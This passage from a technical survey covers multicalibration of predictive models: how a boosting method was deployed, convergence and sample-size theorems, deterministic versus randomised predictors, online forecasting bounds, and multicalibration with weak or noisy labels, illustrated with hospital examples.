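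According to the paper, many of the engineers who adopted the method struggled to say which groups needed protection. They would try a correction only if it worked without tuning, partly because they doubted that settings tuned once would still suit the next training run. They also would not accept any loss of accuracy for better calibration within groups. Tax and colleagues therefore searched for default settings on 35 internal datasets. They rejected any settings that worsened a model's log loss or PRAUC, then chose the remaining settings with the lowest average multicalibration error.

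Multicalibration reached hundreds of models this way, but it was adopted to improve accuracy. An engineer who can't name the groups that matter probably won't check the model's results for those groups afterwards.

### What the proofs cover

When Tax and colleagues introduced MCGrad, they proved that the training loss never rises from one round to the next under suitable step sizes. They also proved that the multicalibration error on the training data is small if the trees fit well and another round would barely change the predictions. They argued, but did not prove, that the predictions eventually change little between rounds.

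Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), most of the same team, filled this gap in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*. If the trees in each round come close enough to the best possible fit, the smallest change in predictions between successive rounds and the error on the training data both shrink at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds. They also prove a much faster, geometric rate for regression functions that respond smoothly to the current prediction. Ordinary trees don't respond smoothly, because a person whose prediction moves from 0.299 to 0.301 can land in a different leaf. Even so, the changes shrank at close to a geometric rate in much of their experiment with trees on five datasets.

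The guarantee for new people is much weaker. Its error term is of order (p/n)^(1/6), where p is the number of functions the method can combine and n is the number of people, so halving the error term takes 64 times as much data. The guarantee also requires n to be larger than p. Pairing each of the 62,200 groups in the ten-attribute dataset with each of ten prediction ranges gives 622,000 functions, so the guarantee would not apply to a dataset of 100,000 people, even if these functions were smooth enough to qualify.

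The experiments are a better guide to how long to train. Error on held-out data was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 people, and after about six rounds on the two with more than 20,000. The held-out error then rose, by up to a third on the smaller datasets, while the training error kept falling. Early stopping is therefore necessary, and on small datasets it should come after very few rounds.

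Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, ask what the trees must be able to express. They analyse a version of the method that uses squared error and stops when no available update would lower it by more than α. By the same argument as for large neural networks, every test with values between −1 and 1 that the updates can express then has a correlation of at most √α with the residuals. What this guarantees depends on the updates:

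| An update can add a correction | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| for a group | Multiaccuracy error of at most √α |
| for a group in one of K ranges of predictions | Multicalibration error of at most K√α + 1/K |
| for a group in all K ranges at once, up in some and down in others | Multicalibration error of at most √α + 1/K |

Richer updates greatly reduce the number of rounds. For an error of 0.1 with K = 20, the second row requires α = 0.00000625, which allows up to 160,000 rounds, while the third row requires α = 0.0025, which allows at most 400.

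Both multicalibration guarantees apply after rounding the predictions into K bins, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that this final step is necessary in general. Suppose people have a feature x between 0 and 1, and their true probability alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 over very narrow intervals of x. The boosted predictor can't fit these alternations and ends up close to f(x) = x. Almost everyone then has a unique prediction that is wrong by about 0.1, so the strict calibration error is large. Rounding puts many intervals into each bin, where their errors cancel. This matters little in practice, because any measure a hospital could compute from a test set already averages over nearby predictions.

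Their paper contains no experiments, and its bound on sample size for trees is far too large to use. With ten features, trees of depth four, 20 bins, 20 rounds and a target error of 0.1, the bound is about 40 trillion people, before constant factors. It also depends on the number of bins, so the guarantee still requires more data when there are more bins, even though the method avoids rounding during training.

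They also describe the result of Haimovich and colleagues as a guarantee only on average over the tests. That seems too harsh, because the bound applies to the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which no single error can exceed. However, the bound weakens as the number of tests grows.

In Ye and Li's framework, which covers most earlier boosting methods, a predictor trained with squared error approaches the function closest to the true probabilities that it can build by adding up the available corrections. The finished predictor is then multicalibrated on every combination of those corrections, which can be a much richer class than the one the user started with. Longer training cannot remove an error that no combination can express.

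Their stopping rule also protects small groups better than MCGrad's does. In each round, the algorithm takes the worst violation it has found and, on separate validation data, multiplies the group's average error by the square root of the group's share of the population. It stops only when this product falls below a tolerance. An average error of 0.1 in a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as 0.01, so training would continue if the tolerance were 0.005. The validation data must then be large enough to measure such an error reliably in a group that small.

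## How much labelled data is needed: from the first bounds to the 2026 theorems

A bound of 40 trillion people for boosted trees could mean that multicalibration is very hard, or only that the proof is loose. Researchers couldn't tell which until April 2026. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* then proved that the required data must grow as about 1/ε³ as the permitted error ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for calibration over the whole population.

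Here ε is the size-weighted multicalibration error from the section on definitions. The sample sizes below omit constants and most logarithmic factors, so they can be used to see how data requirements grow and compare, but not to decide how many patients a hospital should recruit.

### From 1/ε⁷ to 1/ε³

Earlier papers measured error differently, so their bounds first had to be converted. The 2017 algorithm needs on the order of 1/(α^(11/2) γ^(3/2)) labelled examples, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Groups with a share below ε can be ignored, because their size-weighted error can't exceed ε. Setting both α and γ to about ε therefore gives a bound of order 1/ε⁷.

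Randomised methods from 2022 and 2023, including the game-based ones of Haghtalab and colleagues, keep the error below α for every group and bin, using data from about 1/α² people. But a group's total error is the sum of the errors in its bins. To guarantee a total below 0.05 across 20 bins, these methods must keep the error in each bin below 0.0025, which takes about 160,000 people. In general, a total error of ε across 1/ε bins requires an error of at most ε² in each, so the methods need about 1/ε⁴ people.

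A 2025 algorithm by Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues removes another factor by letting the allowance depend on the number of people in the bin. Suppose n people fall evenly into K bins. The number of outcomes in each bin varies by chance by about √(n/K), so the deviations over K bins add up to about √(nK), or √(K/n) per person. Rounding predictions to the bins adds an error of about 1/K per person. Both errors are about ε when K is 1/ε and n is 1/ε³.

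| Method | Growth | People at ε = 0.05 | People at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set boosting (2023) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 trillion | 10²⁰ |
| 2017 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.3 billion | 10¹⁴ |
| Randomised methods (2022 and 2023) | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 | 100 million |
| Randomised method (2025) | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Calibration without groups | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |

The conversion puts level-set boosting at a disadvantage, because Globus-Harris and colleagues bounded a squared error, and their rate for that error is the fifth power. All of these are proven upper bounds, and a method may need much less data than its bound.

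### Why 1/ε³ is necessary

Calibration without groups takes labelled data from only about 1/ε² people, because that is enough to estimate the population's average to within ε, and a predictor can give everyone that average. A lower bound for multicalibration has to rule out shortcuts like this. The best earlier lower bound, from *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, was 1/ε^(5/2), and it applied only to predictors that never randomise.

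The 2026 proof starts with a staircase of true rates. For example, there might be 64 equally common types of people, arranged in 32 pairs. The first type in each pair has a known rate, which rises by about 0.004 from one pair to the next (0.250, 0.254, 0.258 and so on). The second type has either the same rate or a rate about 0.001 higher, and the learner doesn't know which for any of the 32 pairs.

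The next step is to choose groups that force the predictor to follow the staircase. Because the true rates never fall, any prediction v is too high for every type up to some point in the order and too low for every type after it. A test that adds the errors before that point and subtracts those after it would keep them from cancelling, so it would measure the full distance between the predictions and the true rates.

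Each value of v has its own turning point, but the multicalibration error uses one group for all values of v, so groups of the form "the first r types" don't give the result directly. The proof instead builds a small family of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every possible turning point. It splits the first r types into blocks whose lengths are powers of two (the first 44 types become blocks of 32, 8 and 4) and gives each block its own pattern of membership across the groups. With m types, the average distance between predictions and true rates is then at most 6(1 + log₂ m) times the multicalibration error.

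The last step is a counting argument. A predictor that follows the staircase closely enough reveals the hidden answers, so the data must have contained them. Telling apart two rates that differ by about 1/m takes about m² people of that type, and there are m types, so the total is about m³ people. Each step must be about ε, so m is about 1/ε and the total is 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. The formal version considers a list of possible staircases, exponentially long in m, and applies Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can pick the right one from limited information.

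Averaging the squares of the bin errors lowers the exponent from 3 to 3/2, but it doesn't reduce the data needed, because an ordinary error of 0.05 corresponds to a squared error of 0.0025, and 0.0025^(−3/2) is again 8,000. Predicting more than one quantity raises the exponent. For predictions with k components, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* gives an upper bound that grows like 1/ε^(k+2), or 160,000 people for two components at ε = 0.05.

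### A handful of groups

The hard family of groups has to grow as ε shrinks, though only like the fourth power of log(1/ε). If the number of groups is fixed at k, the rate falls back to 1/ε². The groups then divide the population into at most 2^k cells, each containing the people who belong to exactly the same groups. A predictor that gives everyone the average outcome in their cell is multicalibrated, and learning those averages takes labelled data on about 2^k/ε² people.

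At ε = 0.05, this requires fewer people than 1/ε³ for up to four groups, and at ε = 0.01 for up to six. With ten groups at ε = 0.05, it requires about 410,000 people instead of 8,000. The exact requirement between these two regimes is still an open problem.

Cell averages, like the lender's community average, can have a low multicalibration error and still be useless for deciding whom to help. The theorems give the amount of data needed to avoid systematic errors on groups, and a predictor that also distinguishes between a group's members may need more.

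### Predictors that flip coins

The methods that first reached 1/ε³ go through the data one person at a time and form a new prediction rule before each one. For each prediction, the finished predictor picks one of these rules at random. Two patients with identical records can therefore get different scores, and an auditor can't reproduce either. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, showed that this randomness is unnecessary.

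Flipping a randomised predictor's coins once and keeping the results can ruin its calibration when many people share the same record. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, with everyone in a type sharing the same record. The first type never has the outcome and the second always does. A randomised predictor gives the first type 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 2/3. It gives the second type 2/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1/3. Among people with a prediction of 1/3, one in three belongs to the second type, and among those with a prediction of 2/3, two in three do, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If the coins are flipped only once for each type, everyone in that type gets the same prediction. The calibration error is then 1/6 if both types get the same value, and larger if they get different values.

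Types that are neither rare nor very common are the difficult ones. Rare types cause no trouble because thousands of separate coin flips average out, and the learner can estimate the rates of very common types from the data without flipping a coin. With 8,000 people and ε = 0.05, a type that makes up 1% of the population appears about 80 times, but estimating its rate to within 0.05 takes about 400 appearances. The type is also common enough for one unlucky flip to matter. Treating all types as either rare or common would take about 1/ε⁵ people, which is 3.2 million for this ε.

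Noarov and Roth avoid the division. They compute a confidence interval for each type's rate and allow the randomised predictor to use only values near that interval. A common type has a narrow interval, so its coin can hardly change its prediction. A rare type has a wide interval, but its coin affects few people. Fixing the coins is then safe for every type, and the data needed are of order

(1/ε + log|G|)/ε²,

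where G is the list of groups. For 62,200 groups and ε = 0.05, that is about 12,400 people. The best earlier guarantee without randomness grew like 1/ε⁶, which is 64 million people at the same ε before counting the groups.

The problem was already small for tables with many attributes. In the ten-attribute dataset, 100,000 people are spread over a million cells, so few people share a record and fixing the coins in advance would usually work. The new construction matters more for a score based on a few coarse features, such as sex and age band.

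The same technique also reduces the data needed for good decisions. An omnipredictor needs only multiaccuracy on suitable tests and predictions that are right on average above and below each threshold, not calibration at every prediction value. Noarov and Roth achieve this without randomness, using data from about 1/ε² people, times a logarithmic factor, and extend it to a version that applies to each group separately. A hospital that expects its costs to change group by group therefore doesn't need full multicalibration, though it can still use it.

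### Where randomness does save data

Calibrated multiaccuracy, which requires calibration only over the whole population, turned out differently. In November 2026, Lu and colleagues determined its data requirement both with and without randomness. The table applies their formulas, and the corresponding ones for the other two guarantees, to 62,200 groups:

| Guarantee | Data needed, in order of magnitude | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
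|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | log\|G\|/ε² | 4,400 | 110,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | log\|G\|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 6,200 | 210,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | log\|G\|/ε² + (log\|G\|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 11,000 | 590,000 |
| Multicalibration | log\|G\|/ε² + 1/ε³ | 12,400 | 1.1 million |

The saving comes from how the predictor rounds its scores. Suppose the permitted values include 0.4 and 0.5, and someone has a score of 0.47. Ordinary rounding gives 0.5, an error of 0.03. The randomised predictor gives 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, so the average stays at 0.47 and the rounding doesn't worsen multiaccuracy.

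Calibration gets only slightly worse, because people given a prediction of 0.5 come partly from scores below 0.5 and partly from scores above it, and the two errors have opposite signs. Lu and colleagues space the permitted values so that these errors nearly cancel at every value except the lowest and the highest. With m values, the remaining error is about 1/m² instead of 1/m. An error of 0.01 therefore requires about 10 values instead of 100, which leaves more people at each value.

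The cancellation depends on how scores spread over the whole population and may not happen within each group, so the trick doesn't carry over to multicalibration. A deterministic predictor can't use it either, because it gives everyone with the same record the same value. Lu and colleagues prove that the higher requirement is unavoidable for such predictors, and their method for meeting it may take exponential time.

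At ε = 0.05, the deterministic version needs only about a tenth less data than multicalibration. An institution that refuses to randomise scores, as most hospitals would, therefore saves little data by settling for the weaker guarantee, unless it wants a much smaller error.

### Groups too numerous to list

The algorithms that achieve these rates go through the groups one by one, which is infeasible for the 2.6 × 10¹⁶ decision trees with three questions per person. In October 2026, Okoroafor asked how much data a learner needs if it can access the groups only through an ERM oracle, a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best.

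His algorithm needs data on about d/ε³ people, where d is the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class is (see the section on measurement). Earlier algorithms of this kind needed 1/ε⁷ or more. A learner with unlimited computing power could list the groups and would need only 1/ε³ + d/ε². For the trees, d is at most 54, so at ε = 0.05 his oracle algorithm needs up to 430,000 people, and listing the groups reduces that to at most 30,000.

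The gap is partly unavoidable. Okoroafor proves that when d is at least about 1/ε, no learner restricted to a polynomial number of oracle calls can do substantially better in general. The proof uses classes with hidden structure, so a learner that can use the structure of its groups, as is possible with trees, might still beat the bound.

The bound on the number of oracle calls, of order d/ε⁶, is a bigger obstacle. For the trees at ε = 0.05, it comes to about 3.5 billion runs of the routine. The theorem shows that efficient learning with little data is possible in principle, but the boosted-tree methods remain the practical choice. They take only a few dozen rounds, though their guarantees are much weaker.

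### Predictions made in sequence

Some forecasters must predict outcomes one at a time, and the outcomes may follow no fixed distribution. Known multicalibration algorithms keep the total error after T predictions to about T^(2/3). The average error per prediction is then about 1/T^(1/3), so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ predictions. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even with only three groups that don't overlap.

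In the hard example, the forecaster learns the true probability before every prediction, but announcing it honestly still produces error. If a million forecasts use 100 different probabilities equally often, each occurs 10,000 times. By chance, the number of times the event happens misses its expected value by about 40 for each probability, or 4,000 in total. A forecaster who cares only about overall calibration can shade later predictions away from the true probability to cancel earlier misses. Earlier work had shown that this brings the error slightly below T^(2/3). The three groups prevent this cancellation by separating predictions well above the true probability, predictions well below it, and honest predictions. Error from shading builds up in the first two groups, while chance error from honest predictions builds up in the third.

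These groups depend on the forecaster's own predictions. If groups depend only on recorded features, the rate for a fixed number of them is the same as for plain calibration, but a number that grows like (log T)³ is again enough to force a rate of T^(2/3).

### What the rates mean for 10,000 people

With 10,000 labelled people and 62,200 groups, Noarov and Roth's formula gives an error of about 0.054. This allows an average error of about 0.11 among the members of a group that makes up half of the population, and 0.54 for a group that makes up 10%. For a group that makes up less than 5%, the allowed average error exceeds 1, so the formula guarantees nothing.

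Protecting small groups by lowering ε takes a lot of data. To keep the error within a 1% group below 0.05, ε has to be 0.0005, and 1/ε³ is then 8 billion people. The number is so large partly because the same ε applies to every group, so the error on large groups must also be about 0.0005, which is stricter than needed. Estimating the 1% group's average to within 0.05 takes about 740 members, or a sample of 74,000 people. Even that is seven times what the hospital has, and a better algorithm can't make up for the missing members.

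The lower bound is also a poor guide to planning. Its proof requires at least 16 types of people. With the proof's constants and true rates between 1/4 and 3/4, the argument applies only when ε is below about two in a million, so it doesn't prove that a hospital needs 8,000 people for an error of 0.05. The groups in the hard example are also patterns from coding theory that no hospital would choose. Hansen and colleagues found that ordinary training on real data often leaves little group error to correct.

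The growth rate does carry over, so in the worst case halving the multicalibration error takes eight times as much data, rather than four. A hospital with 10,000 patients can usually get a smaller error by settling for a weaker guarantee. If it uses one fixed treatment threshold, for example, two checks per group are enough. Noarov and Roth's general bound for a finite list of tests, log(number of tests)/ε², then gives an error of about 0.034 instead of 0.054. With only three groups, cell averages would reduce the error to about 0.03, though with the loss of detail described above.

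### Weak and noisy labels

When labels are expensive, cheaper ones may help. For example, a hospital may have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and many other patients who are untested. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to measure and correct multicalibration error from such data.

Their method needs the overall rate of the disease, π. For each group and bin of predictions, the error is

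π × (share of confirmed cases in the group and bin) − (average over all patients of the prediction, counted as 0 outside the group and bin).

Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and 20% of the confirmed cases are women over 60 with a prediction of 0.3. Then 2% of all patients are women over 60 who have both that prediction and the disease. If women over 60 with that prediction make up 5% of all patients, the model implies only 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%. The difference is 0.005, and the true rate among these women is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. The calculation doesn't use any individual's negative test result.

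The result depends heavily on π. If the disease rate were 7.5%, the same data would imply that the predictions for these women were exactly right. The confirmed cases must also be a random sample of all cases. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, the correction will make the predictions for that group too low, as with the unrecorded heart attacks.

A related formula works with two samples that contain different, known proportions of cases, even if nobody knows which individuals are the cases. It also works with noisy labels if the error rate is known for each label and the errors are unrelated to people's features. The people marked positive then form one sample and the people marked negative form the other.

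Futami and Ishida tested their methods on four tabular datasets with six kinds of model, using the true labels only to check the results. Estimates from confirmed cases and from mixed samples mostly stayed close to the true multicalibration error. Estimates were less reliable in a third setting, where each case comes with a probability instead of a plain label, probably because those probabilities came from another imperfect model. Corrections with weak labels could improve models trained on clean labels, and were especially useful for models trained on weak labels, which started with larger errors.

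In these controlled tests, the researchers created the weak labels themselves, so they knew how the labels arose. In one comparison they also used clean labels to choose between their algorithm and two simpler methods, which a hospital without clean labels couldn't do. Their bound on the data needed grows like 1/ε⁴ when error is measured as the largest in any single bin, and like 1/ε⁸ after the same conversion applied to the older bounds.

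Weak labels help most when unlabelled records are plentiful and confirmed cases are not too rare, but they help less with small groups. A hospital with 100,000 patients and 500 confirmed cases can count the members of a 1% group precisely. If the disease is equally common in that group, though, only about five of the confirmed cases will belong to it, and the estimate of the group's error will depend on those five people.
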